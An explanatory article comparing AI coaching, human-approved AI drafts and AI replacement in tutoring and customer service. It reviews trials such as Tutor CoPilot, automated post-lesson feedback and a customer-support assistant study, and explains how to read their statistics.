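# AI that coaches tutors, counsellors and service workers compared with AI that replaces them

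## Coaching, approved drafts and replacement

Interactive care work is work that helps people through conversation, as tutors, counsellors, family doctors and customer support agents do. The term combines two older ones. Doerflinger (2022), in *Social interactions at work*, defined interactive work as work that consists of exchanges with customers, patients, students or clients, and stressed that the client co-produces the service. For example, a tutor can do little about a misconception the student never voices. Nelson (2011), in *For Love or Money*, described a broad definition of care that includes face-to-face services that develop a person's health or skills, and so covers education and social services as well as nursing. Customer support does not fit neatly into Nelson's definition, but it also involves a helper talking someone through a problem.

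Organisations can now use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in these conversations in three ways. With coaching, AI advises the worker before, during or after the conversation, and the worker decides what to say. With approved drafts, AI writes each reply, and a human approves, edits or replaces it before it goes out. With replacement, AI talks to the student, client or customer without a human reading its messages first.

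The same model can coach a worker, draft replies for the worker to approve, or replace the worker. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argued in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that how far an AI system acts without its user is a design decision, separate from the system's capability. A very capable system that has to consult a person before every action still has little autonomy. Better models therefore don't determine which arrangement to choose, though they change how much a human check is likely to add.

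### One wrong answer in a maths chat

Suppose a twelve-year-old on a tutoring platform adds 1/4 and 1/2 and types 2/6 because she added the numerators and denominators separately.

When a tutor has an AI coach, the student's message goes to the tutor, and the AI cannot reply to the student directly. The tutor presses a button, the software sends the last few messages to a language model, and a handful of possible replies appear, perhaps one asking the student to draw a quarter and a half. The tutor sends one, rewrites one or ignores them all. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool of the same name that works this way. A bad suggestion reaches the student only if the tutor uses it, but nothing stops a wrong reply that the tutor writes. Suggestions that appear mid-conversation are called live suggestions. Coaching can also come after the lesson, as feedback on the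 transcript, or before it, as practice with a simulated student.

With approved drafts, the model writes first. The software gives it the question, the student's answer and perhaps a note on the likely misconception. The tutor then approves, edits or rejects the reply, and the student sees only the final version. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of this arrangement in British schools, using Google's LearnLM model. The tutor is usually the only person who can stop a bad reply. A distracted tutor who is approving drafts sends the model's words, whereas with a coach she would send her own. This leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. The distinction is less clear if a coached tutor clicks on the top suggestion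 every time.

When AI replaces the tutor, a student who answers 2/6 to a quarter plus a half gets a reply within seconds, before any person has checked it. Khan Academy, the non-profit behind the AI tutor Khanmigo, lets teachers read their students' chat histories and alerts them when its moderation system flags a conversation, but by then the student has seen the reply. Students can also object to errors themselves. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI tutors on questions for the GRE (an American graduate admissions exam), gave students a button for disputing the answer to a practice problem. These disputes are useful, but a student who adds fractions incorrectly is poorly placed to notice when the tutor gets them wrong.

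### Why tutoring is the main test case

Tutoring is unusually easy to study. Researchers can test whether it worked by giving the student a new problem to solve alone, often the same day, whereas a counsellor's client may take months to improve and may do so for reasons unrelated to the counselling. Chat tutoring also leaves a full transcript. There is also a decent benchmark for human tutors. *Homework Helper or AI Tutor*, by the SCALE Initiative, a Stanford education research group, cites a 2026 synthesis in which Susanna Loeb and Carly Robinson put the average effect of human tutoring at 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations (a unit explained below), which is large for education.

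*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford centre that studies tutoring, is the most useful guide to why human tutoring works and what AI might change about it. It covers "high-impact tutoring", which has six features: at least three sessions and 90 minutes a week during the school day for at least ten weeks, groups of four or fewer, a consistent and trained tutor, instruction that responds to data on the student, vetted materials, and a strong relationship between student and tutor. Such programmes have roughly twice the effect of tutoring outside school, probably because students don't have to opt in or find a way to get there. The relationship also seems to matter for attendance. In Washington, D.C., students were 7% less likely to miss school on days when they had a tutoring session.

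The centre then ranks four tutoring models by "relational intensity", meaning how deep and consistent the human connection is. These models only partly match the three arrangements above.

| Model | Who talks to the student | The centre's rating of the evidence | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person or remote tutoring | Human tutor, with no AI in the session | Robust; highly effective | None (the usual baseline) |
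| Human tutoring with AI support | Human tutor | Emergent; potentially as effective as ordinary tutoring, or more so | Coaching |
| AI tutoring with human support | AI, while a person oversees and steps in | Emergent; depends on implementation | Approved drafts, or replacement with an adult nearby |
| AI-only tutoring | AI | Emergent; effectiveness unknown | Replacement |

The term "AI tutoring with human support" covers two different jobs, checking the AI's replies and encouraging children to use it. One of the centre's examples is the British trial, where a tutor vetted every message. Vetting can stop wrong replies, but it may not help a child who never logs on. Another example is a pair of randomised trials in two American school districts, where adults checked in on children and encouraged them to use an AI reading platform. The check-ins raised engagement, but usage stayed too low to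 expect gains, and reading did not improve. Encouraging children to log on also does nothing to correct wrong replies.

The centre's case against AI-only tutoring rests mostly on poor attendance. In the same two districts, 40% to 47% of the students left to work alone never used the platform, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week. In a separate study of 181,000 students with a maths practice platform, 41% never logged on and only 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. These figures are good evidence that handing out logins doesn't work, but much weaker evidence about how well AI teaches students who do use it. A school could in principle fix attendance by putting the AI session on the timetable. The centre comes close to conceding this when it asks for AI-led sessions to have the same scheduled, supervised time as human ones.

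### How to read the trials

A company with 1,000 tutors may want to know whether a coaching tool helps. If tutors choose for themselves, the keen ones will take the tool, and they may get better results anyway. So researchers use random assignment to give the tool to 500 tutors and keep the other 500 as a control group. Only chance separates the groups at the start, so if their students' results later differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause. What the control group gets matters a great deal. It may be ordinary tutoring, a written hint or nothing useful. In StudentBench, the control students watched videos unrelated to the exam.

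Suppose 64% of students pass a quiz when their tutor has the tool, against 60% in the control group. The difference is 4 percentage points, or a relative rise of nearly 7%, so it's worth checking which figure a headline uses. This is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect of offering the tool, including to tutors who never opened it. If only 40% of tutors used the tool, and the offer had no effect for the rest, the effect where tutors did use it is 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points. The 4-point effect is the relevant one for a school district deciding whether to buy the tool, while the 10-point effect is closer to what a designer wants to know.

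To compare results from different tests, researchers divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 to 0.37 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to between the 61st and 64th. An effect in SD can also depend on who used the tool. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites a remote programme, part human and part software, with an effect of 0.05 SD overall and 0.26 SD among students who put in the recommended hours. Part of that gap presumably comes from the extra tutoring, and part probably comes from differences between the students who put in the hours and those who didn't.

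Chance affects every estimate, so researchers report an interval around it. If a trial were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. A 95% credible interval comes from Bayesian statistics, in which researchers state their prior assumptions and update them with the data. If those assumptions and the model are right, the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect.

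When an interval for a difference includes zero, the two arrangements might be equally good, or the trial might have been too small to tell. To claim equality, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they pick a margin too small to matter and check that the whole interval falls inside it. Northcutt and colleagues chose 0.25 SD for AI tutors against human ones, which came to 4.09 percentage points, or about one question on a 27-question test. Their 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.18 points in the human tutors' favour to 1.03 in the AI's, so the two counted as equivalent. But the margin was generous, because AI tutoring beat no tutoring by only about 6 points. An AI tutor could have provided less than half the benefit of a human one and still counted as equivalent. The interval they found is tighter than the margin, and at the end least favourable to AI, an AI tutor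 provides about a third less benefit than a human one.

### Coached worker, uncoached worker, AI alone

A trial can compare coached workers with uncoached ones, AI alone with uncoached workers, or coached workers with AI alone. Researchers seldom make the last comparison, which is the one an employer needs when choosing between coaching its staff and replacing them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI across many kinds of task. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 SD. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in that subset people with AI did 0.35 SD worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The size of that shortfall may not carry over to a maths lesson or a counselling session, but a tutor or counsellor who improves with AI may still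 do worse than the AI would alone. An exploratory analysis also found that adding AI helped people most where the AI alone was better than the person alone. A large coaching effect could therefore be a sign that replacing the worker would produce even better results.

Can one get the missing comparison by subtraction? Sometimes. Take some invented pass rates on the same quiz:

- Uncoached tutors: 60%
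- Coached tutors: 66%
- AI alone: 63%

In one trial, coaching added 6 points to tutors' results, and in another, AI alone beat uncoached tutors by 3 points. This puts coached tutors 3 points ahead of AI alone, but the comparison works only because uncoached tutors had the same 60% baseline in both trials.

Suppose instead that the AI trial used veteran tutors, whose students pass 70% of the time, and that 73% of the AI's students passed. The subtraction still gives coaching a 3-point lead. But if the two trials had similar students and quizzes, AI alone is 7 points ahead of the coached tutors, 73% to 66%. Real baselines vary at least this much. Gurung and colleagues cite average effects of 0.59 SD for tutoring by certified teachers and 0.21 SD for tutoring by non-professionals, and a trial report may call either group "human tutors".

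A mismatch in population can distort the comparison just as much. With the original figures, suppose the AI trial made every student use the system, but 45% of students at the school that wants to buy it will never open it. If students without any tutoring pass at 50%, and those who never open the system are otherwise like everyone else, the school's pass rate with AI is 0.55 × 63 + 0.45 × 50, or about 57%, and coaching's lead grows from 3 points to 9.

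Outcome measures have to match as well. A three-point gain on a quiz about today's lesson isn't equivalent to a three-point gain on a year-end exam, even after converting both to standard deviations, because tutoring usually raises scores more on a narrow test than on a broad one. Even when everything matches, subtracting one trial's estimate from the other's combines their uncertainties. If each estimate has a margin of error of 3 points, the difference has a margin of about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

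People often confuse these comparisons. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, from the education think tank FutureEd, treats the LearnLM results as a sign that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", although a human tutor had reviewed every message. Arguments for AI in this kind of work also often fail to state what AI is being compared with. According to *The Irreducible Link*, a review in La Vie des idées, the sociologist Allison Pugh sorts these arguments into "better than nothing", "better than humans" and "better together". "Better than nothing" is a claim about people who would otherwise get no help, and it can be true of a system that should not replace a competent tutor.

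The study by Gurung and colleagues comes closer than most to the missing comparison between AI that coaches tutors and AI that replaces them. It followed 635 students at an American middle school who practised maths with adaptive software alone in the autumn, then with added help from remote human tutors in the spring. Among students with mid-range prior test scores, growth on a standardised test was 61% higher with the tutors. But no group stayed on software alone in the spring, so other changes during the year could account for part of the gain. The tutors also supplemented the software rather than doing the teaching themselves with AI advice.

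### Outcomes, errors and skill

An average improvement in student outcomes can hide AI errors that nobody catches. A tool could raise the pass rate from 60% to 66% while telling one student in a hundred something false, and the trial would count as a success. That error rate may be tolerable in a lesson on fractions, but not in a conversation about suicide or drug doses. Counting corrections isn't enough to measure how well tutors catch errors, because fixing eight bad drafts is excellent work if there were nine and poor work if there were forty. Researchers also need an independent check of the drafts the tutors let through, or have to plant errors themselves.

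Using an AI tool may also change how well a worker performs without it. An experienced tutor may lose an ability she had (deskilling), and a novice may never acquire it because the tool did the part that would have taught her (missed skill formation). A tutor may also learn from seeing good suggestions every day. Results measured with the tool switched on can't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose a new tutor's students pass at 66% with coaching. Without it, they might still pass at 66%, or at 60%, the rate for tutors who never had the tool, or at 55%. Only a withdrawal test, which compares unaided performance after a period of use with that of people who never had the tool, would show which. Wang and colleagues left for future work how well tutors retain what they learn, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled estimates do not establish effects on learning or skill retention.

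## Coaching tutors during and after lessons

Tutor CoPilot, the live-suggestion tool from the fractions example, is the most closely studied AI coach for tutors. Stanford researchers built it for FEV Tutor, an American company whose tutors taught maths by text chat, and tested it in schools in spring 2024. Dorottya Demszky, also at Stanford, leads separate research on automated feedback for teachers and tutors after lessons. There is better evidence that live suggestions help students learn. Feedback after lessons has so far shown little sign of doing so, but there is better evidence that it changes how people teach when no AI is helping them.

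### How Tutor CoPilot works

FEV's tutors often answered a mistake with a stock phrase such as "Please try again", or gave away the answer. An off-the-shelf language model wasn't reliably better. In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a chat in which a child had worked out 15 − 6 as 11. GPT-4 congratulated the child on getting it right.

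Their fix, the Bridge method, came from experienced teachers thinking aloud. Two maths teachers rewrote tutors' replies to real mistakes and met a researcher every week to explain what they had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why. Two more teachers then checked the resulting procedure, which consists of three decisions made before anyone writes a reply:

- What kind of error is it? The student may have guessed, misread the question, slipped, or had the right idea without being able to apply it.
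- Which strategy fits? Options include a hint, a simpler question and a worked example.
- What is the strategy for? A question might serve to diagnose the mistake, or to get the student to explain herself.

A teacher might judge that the girl who added 1/4 and 1/2 and got 2/6 doesn't yet understand what she is adding, and choose a simpler question to reveal the misunderstanding. The teacher could ask whether 2/6 of a pizza is more or less than half a pizza.

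To test the method, the researchers asked other teachers to compare new replies with the original tutor's on a scale from −2 to 2, where scores above zero favour the new reply. GPT-4 on its own averaged 0.54 for overall preference. Given an expert's three decisions, it averaged 0.95, which is 76% higher. With randomly chosen decisions it averaged only 0.32, so the extra detail in the prompt can't explain the gain. When GPT-4 made the three decisions itself, it averaged 1.02, about the same as with the expert's. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model go through the steps, whoever makes the choices. Replies written by expert teachers still scored highest, at 1.26. These scores are teachers' opinions of single replies, though, and no student saw the replies.

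When the tutor clicks the button in the chat window, Tutor CoPilot replaces the student's and tutor's names with placeholders, then sends GPT-4 the ten most recent messages, the lesson topic and instructions based on Bridge. The tutor gets three suggested replies, each using a different strategy. The tutor can rewrite or ignore them, ask for a new version, or choose from seven more strategies in a menu.

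Tutors in early pilots preferred the suggestions when the model received more of the conversation, but every extra message sends more of a child's words to an outside company, and removing names doesn't remove phone numbers or family stories. The first pilot version took more than 30 seconds to respond, a long wait for a nine-year-old, so the developers had to speed it up before the trial.

### The 2024 trial

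The November 2025 version of the paper by Wang and colleagues covers 783 tutors and 1,013 students in a large school district in the southern United States, from 27 March to 17 May 2024. Earlier versions gave 900 tutors and 1,800 students, and press coverage still repeats those figures. FEV randomly assigned 900 tutors at the outset, but only 783 taught a student from the district during the trial. The students were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level the previous spring. The tutors were full-time employees who had been at the company for an average of 21 months, so they were more experienced than the researchers' frequent use of "novice" might suggest.

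The researchers randomly assigned tutors to receive coaching or not. The platform matched each child with whichever tutor was free, so the same child could have a coached tutor on Monday and an uncoached one on Wednesday. This design works well for measuring what happens in a single session but poorly for measuring effects that build up over months.

The main outcome was whether students passed the exit ticket, a short test at the end of a lesson that they take without help and must pass to move on to the next topic. They passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had access to the tool and 62% of sessions with control tutors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 7 percentage points. It may be slightly too narrow, because the calculation treats each student-tutor pair as independent, although the researchers assigned the tool tutor by tutor. A model that allows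 for differences between tutors gave a difference of 3.7 points, still distinguishable from zero.

Students who never attempted the exit ticket counted as not passing, so the 4-point gain reflects both how many students attempted it and how many of those passed. In control sessions, 84% of students attempted the ticket and 73% of those passed. With the tool, the figures were about 86% and 76%. Roughly a third of the gain therefore came from more students attempting the ticket, and the rest from a higher pass rate among those who did. The rise in attempts is small enough to be chance.

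The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% for tutors whom FEV had rated in the bottom third before the trial, and from 61% to 68% for the least experienced third. The lowest-rated tutors gained 5.9 points more than the highest-rated, but the standard error was 3.6, so the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tool brings weaker tutors up to the level of stronger ones. That is plausible, and would fit with the gains that novices in customer support have made from AI suggestions, but the evidence is too uncertain for a buyer to rely on yet.

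#### Access and use

The 4-point effect is an intention-to-treat effect, so it covers all tutors with access to the tool, including many who hardly used it and nearly four in ten who never opened it. Wang and colleagues estimate that the pass rate rose by 14 points, from 62% to 76%, in sessions where the tutor did use it. Together, the two figures imply that tutors used the tool in roughly 29% of sessions (4 ÷ 14). This is consistent with the platform's logs, which show that tutors opened it in 599 of 2,014 sessions.

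The 14-point figure assumes that access made no difference in the 71% of sessions where tutors didn't press the button, which may not be quite true. Tutors in the treatment group received extra training, which included slides of good replies to real mistakes and role-play in pairs. A tutor might also remember a good question suggested in an earlier session and ask it again without pressing the button. If either helped students, the effect of pressing the button is smaller than 14 points. The estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from about 4 to 24 points.

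#### What tutors did differently

The researchers trained classifiers, small models that sort messages into categories, and ran them on about 241,000 tutor messages to see how the tool changed the teaching. Tutors with access to the tool prompted students to explain their reasoning about 10% more often and used generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" about 10% less often. They also seemed to ask more guiding questions and give away fewer answers, but those differences were less certain.

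Tutors sent about 58 messages per session and asked for an explanation in only about 3% of them, so the 10% increase comes to about one extra prompt every six sessions. Even if all the extra prompts fell in the sessions where tutors used the tool, that is well under one per session. It's hard to believe that this alone moved the pass rate by 14 points in those sessions. More likely, the classifiers missed much of what changed. The researchers had to drop the categories for hints and for explanations of a concept because the classifiers couldn't identify them reliably, and tutors in interviews praised the tool for explanations in particular, such as how a mean differs from a median.

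Students reported no difference in any of the five things they rated after sessions: the tutor, the session, how much the tutor cared about their maths, how much the tutor cared about understanding, and their own ability to learn hard maths. Tutors already averaged 4.7 out of 5 without the tool, which left little room to improve, and children who kept changing tutors had little chance to form a view of any of them.

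Tutors' ratings of themselves didn't differ between the groups either. When asked whether they had become better at helping students fix mistakes over the past three months, both groups agreed, averaging about 4.6 out of 5. If the researchers had surveyed only the tutors with the tool, they might have credited it with an improvement that the control group also reported.

In a group interview, 18 tutors with access were mostly positive, though managers from FEV sat in on the call. Their main complaint was that suggestions were sometimes "too smart" for the child's grade, so tutors had to simplify them before sending. Having a person in the middle can help because the tutor was better than GPT-4 at judging what a particular eight-year-old would follow.

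#### Cost

The model's usage fees came to $1,419.66 over two months for 429 tutors, or about $20 per tutor per year. Wang and colleagues compare this with an estimate of at least $4,800 per teacher per year for a conventional coaching programme. The comparison makes the tool look cheaper than it was, because the $20 leaves out the engineering work and the tutors' training, which took two to three weeks. The figure is also low because tutors used the tool lightly. If tutors had opened it in every session, the fees might have been a still very low $70 or so per tutor per year.

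FEV had a stake in the result, and Rose Wang, one of the two lead authors, worked part-time for the company to build the tool into its platform. According to *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, FEV put Tutor CoPilot into all its sessions after the study but had shut down by January 2025. Other companies have since adapted the idea, including Eedi, whose tutors approved AI-written messages in the study *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*.

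### From exit tickets to a year of maths

An exit ticket tests a lesson minutes after the tutor stops helping, so a student can pass it and forget the method within days. The researchers had originally planned to use a standardised year-end maths test as their main outcome, and said so before they had the data. Students who had more of their sessions with coached tutors scored no higher on that test. The estimated effect was −0.004 standard deviations, with an interval of about 0.1 either side.

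That isn't strong evidence that the tool fails to help in the long run. The study lasted seven weeks, and most students had very few sessions with a coached tutor, so only a large effect would have shown up. Wang and colleagues instead offer a back-of-the-envelope estimate for a full course of 30 sessions:

- A 4-point higher chance of passing in each of 30 sessions gives 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 extra exit tickets.
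- In the previous year's data, each extra ticket passed went with a year-end score 0.02 SD higher.
- So the expected gain is 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.024 SD.

This would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Human tutoring has an average effect of 0.29 to 0.37 SD, so the coach would add roughly a twelfth or less to the tutor's effect. If tutors used the tool in every session and the 14-point estimate held, the same calculation gives 0.084 SD.

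The second step is the weak one because students who pass more exit tickets may be quicker or more diligent than others with the same starting score, and would then have done better in the year-end test anyway. If so, helping a student pass one more ticket raises their year-end score by less than 0.02 SD. Directly testing for an effect as small as 0.024 SD would take a year-long trial with about 16,000 students. At $20 a tutor, a school district might reasonably buy the tool without waiting for that trial.

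The trial had no group of students who worked with the AI alone, so it did not show whether the human tutors added anything to GPT-4, which a district also considering an AI tutor would need to know. The Bridge ratings suggest that the comparison would have been worth making, because teachers preferred even GPT-4's unaided replies to the ones FEV's tutors had written. But a model that accepts 11 as the answer to 15 − 6 clearly needs supervision. The trial also did not include a withdrawal test.

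All these results come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By late 2026, several generations of much stronger models had replaced it. A current model would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes and use language better suited to a fourth-grader, and it could look at the shared whiteboard, which Tutor CoPilot could not. The 4-point effect is therefore more likely to understate than overstate what the same design could do today. But a better model doesn't make a busy tutor press the button, and if tutors consult the coach in under a third of lessons, most of any improvement never reaches the student. An AI tutor working alone would pass on the whole improvement, along with any remaining mistakes.

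### Feedback after the lesson

Tutors have little time to read advice during a lesson, so automated feedback comes afterwards. Software records and transcribes the session, then searches the transcript for particular habits. Within a few hours or days, the tutor gets a private page of statistics and examples from her own teaching.

Demszky's group has studied "uptake" more than any other tutoring habit. Uptake means acknowledging what a student has said and building on it. If a student says "I added 30 to 70," asking "Where did the 70 come from?" is uptake, but saying "Please turn to your partner" is not. The researchers trained a model to distinguish real replies from replies picked at random from elsewhere, so it had to learn how closely a reply depends on what came before. It scores each reply from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.8 counts as uptake. The scores correlate moderately with expert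 judgement (0.54), but they don't show whether following up on the student's idea was a good move at that moment.

Three randomised trials tested such feedback in online teaching. *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers’ Uptake of Student Ideas* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,136 volunteer instructors who each taught about ten students in a free programming course. All of them could find their feedback on the course website, and a random half also got a weekly email reminding them to look. The reminder raised the share who had looked at least once from 18% to 71%. *M-Powering Teachers* (Demszky and Liu, 2023) studied 414 mentors, mostly graduate students, who were guiding high schoolers through research projects one-to-one. A random half or so of the mentors received the feedback. Demszky had a financial relationship with the mentoring company.

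The newest study is *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026). It covered 1,030 volunteer tutors, most of them high school students, who were preparing groups of up to ten learners for the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. These tutors got written suggestions from GPT-4 Turbo as well as statistics. The sessions ran in the spring of 2024, so the model was about as old as Tutor CoPilot's.

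| Setting | Effect on teaching | Effect on students |
|---|---|---|
| Programming course, groups of ten | Uptake up 7% from the reminder, or 13% for instructors who looked because of it; more questions; no change in talk time | Suggestive signs of higher satisfaction and more homework completed; no final exam |
| Research mentoring, one-to-one | Uptake up 9%; mentors' share of the talking down from 72% to 69% | 4% more willing to recommend the programme and 5% more optimistic about their academic future; no change in mentor reviews or publications; no test scores |
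| SAT maths, groups of up to ten | Questions drawing out learners' ideas up 8%; uptake up 9%; no change in talk time | Spoken reasoning up 15%; no change in practice tests, attendance or ratings |

The effects on teaching are modest but fairly consistent, and they extend in part to ordinary classrooms. In *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues report on 224 maths and science teachers in Utah who used an app called TeachFX. Teachers who received personal feedback asked 20% more "focusing" questions, which probe a student's thinking, but nothing else about their classroom talk changed. According to Education Week's *Teachers Ask Better Questions With Feedback That’s Frequent, Personal, and AI-Generated* (2023), every teacher in the study had the basic version of the app, which already analysed recordings of their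 lessons, so the 20% is the effect of adding personal feedback to an existing tool. Education Week also reports that 532 teachers were randomised, far more than the 224 in the results. If teachers left the two groups for different reasons, the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial usually is.

The evidence that feedback to tutors helps students is weak. Only the SAT trial measured anything like learning, and it found no improvement. Learners whose tutors got feedback scored 0.7 percentage points lower on practice tests, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher. This null result is much more informative than Tutor CoPilot's year-end one because it makes a worthwhile benefit within the four-week course unlikely. Scores on the SAT itself might have shown a different result, but the researchers didn't have them.

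The changes in teaching may have been too small to matter. Learners in the control group voiced their reasoning about 1.6 times an hour, so a 15% increase is one extra instance every four hours, shared among everyone in the group. The effect was also diluted because the system delivered feedback in only 56% of the cases where it should have in the second course, and because some control tutors had received feedback in earlier courses. Correcting for missed deliveries raises the estimates by only about a sixth.

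#### Why the tutors kept talking

Tutors in the SAT trial did over 90% of the talking and continued to do so after seeing this figure on their feedback page. But all 17 tutors whom the platform's staff interviewed said they had read the page, and most recalled acting on it. Three independently described switching from "any questions?" to "what questions do you have?", a phrase the researchers had written into GPT-4 Turbo's instructions.

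The tutors couldn't make learners respond. When the interviewer asked what was hardest about tutoring, by far the most common answer was getting learners to engage. A tutor can decide to ask a better question in the next session, but her share of the talking also depends on whether her learners, up to ten teenagers with their microphones off, reply. One tutor said that when nobody responded, she would just explain the problem again.

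Demszky, Hicke and colleagues had anticipated some of this, and for half the tutors who received feedback, they also showed learners how much of the talking their group had done. This made no further difference to the sessions. The figure described the whole group, so a learner who spoke up more could barely change it, and learners who took part by typing felt that it ignored them. An earlier tool called Talk Meter, which the paper also describes, showed the balance of talk on screen during one-to-one maths tutoring and raised students' share by 13% to 14%. With a single student, the number changes as soon as the student speaks. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since the SAT learners saw their figure only once, when they joined the next session.

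A pilot on the same SAT platform found that giving feedback to both tutors and learners improved practice test scores. The larger trial did not reproduce that result, which is a good reason to be wary of small, promising studies of these tools.

#### Teaching without the AI present

Feedback after the lesson gives clearer evidence of workers' own skill than live suggestions do. When a tutor uses Tutor CoPilot, a good question in the transcript may be hers or GPT-4's. A mentor who gets feedback on Monday teaches without AI on Thursday, so any improvement is something she can do herself. The 9% rise in uptake among mentors is therefore a change in unaided performance, whereas the 4-point rise in exit tickets occurred while tutors had AI help.

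It's less clear how long such changes last. Among mentors, 74% opened the feedback after their first session and only about 30% by the eighth. Their extra uptake mostly persisted anyway, so they may have formed a lasting habit, but the effect on talk time had vanished by the final session. In the programming course, the improvement was largest in the third week and then shrank, although uptake in the fifth week was still higher than in the control group. In all of these trials, the feedback continued for almost the whole period that the researchers measured. Because the platforms already record the lessons, researchers could easily test whether the changes last without feedback, by no longer sending it to some of the tutors and continuing to analyse the transcripts.

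## Coaching customer service and sales staff

The closest thing to a test of what happens when live suggestions are withdrawn comes from customer service, where an AI assistant sometimes crashed and its users had to work without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied this assistant at a large business software company. The company's human support staff, most of whom worked in the Philippines, used chat to answer technical questions from small American businesses. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

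### How the assistant learned from good agents

When a customer writes "I can't log in", the cause could be anything from caps lock to a software fault. The best agents tended to ask more questions before diagnosing the problem, which took longer at first but made them less likely to fix the wrong one. That kind of judgement is hard to turn into a rule for new staff.

The firm that built the assistant took a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on the software company's past chats. Labels on the chats recorded whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered that agent a top performer. The model could learn from these labels which replies tended to go with quick, successful chats. The firm then trained it to favour replies that showed empathy, pointed to the right documentation and avoided unprofessional language.

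During a chat, the agent saw suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents, and could send, edit or ignore them. The customer did not see the suggestions. Agents followed 38% of them on average. The suggestions drew on the habits of the company's best staff, unlike Tutor CoPilot's strategies, which came from outside experts.

### The staggered rollout

The study covers 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. Of these agents, 1,636 got the assistant, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Managers decided who got it and when, so this was not a full randomised trial. But their choices were limited because each agent first needed a three-hour training session, only two people taught the sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers also had to keep enough people on chat, so they sent members of the same team to different sessions.

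The researchers could therefore compare agents who already had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet or never got it. Suppose an agent resolves 2.0 issues an hour before getting the assistant and 2.5 after, while similar colleagues without it go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 issues an hour. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

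Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it, but those who got it had already been resolving 2.0. After adjusting for each agent's starting level, time in the job and changes that affected everyone, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 issues an hour, or 15%, much less than the raw gap of 0.8 between the two groups.

Managers might still have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the date their team first got access, and the estimate rose to 0.55. The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents. Its results were similar, but the researchers couldn't identify the control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the assistant with everyone else. Agents almost certainly became more productive, though the 15% figure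 is less certain.

### Faster chats and politer customers

| Outcome | Before the assistant | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | Up 0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | Down 3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | Up 0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | Up 1.3 points, which could be chance |
| Net promoter score (percentage who would recommend the agent minus percentage who would not) | 80 | No real change |
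| Tone of customers' messages, from −1 to 1 | 0.14 | Up 0.18 (half a standard deviation) |
| Chats in which the customer asked for a manager | About 6% | Down by almost a quarter |

Nearly all of the productivity gain came from agents finishing each chat sooner and handling more chats at once. They didn't clearly solve a larger share of problems. Customers wrote more politely and were less likely to ask for a manager, but they were no more likely to recommend the agent.

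Attrition among agents with less than six months in the job also fell by about 10 percentage points, from a baseline of 25%. This evidence is weaker than the rest because an agent only leaves once, so the researchers couldn't compare the same person before and after getting the AI. If managers gave licences to people they expected to stay, the estimate is too high.

The gains varied widely with agents' skill and experience. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no gain. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, but those with more than a year in the job did not improve. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 issues an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months.

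The most skilled agents also had small but statistically significant declines in resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations may have distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. The second explanation fits the fact that top agents followed more recommendations over time, even though they benefited little from them.

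The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems. Chats about payroll and account access, which made up half the total, became about 10% shorter, while those about less common topics became 14% shorter. An agent who resets passwords every day needs no help doing so, but may never have set up a wage deduction for child support.

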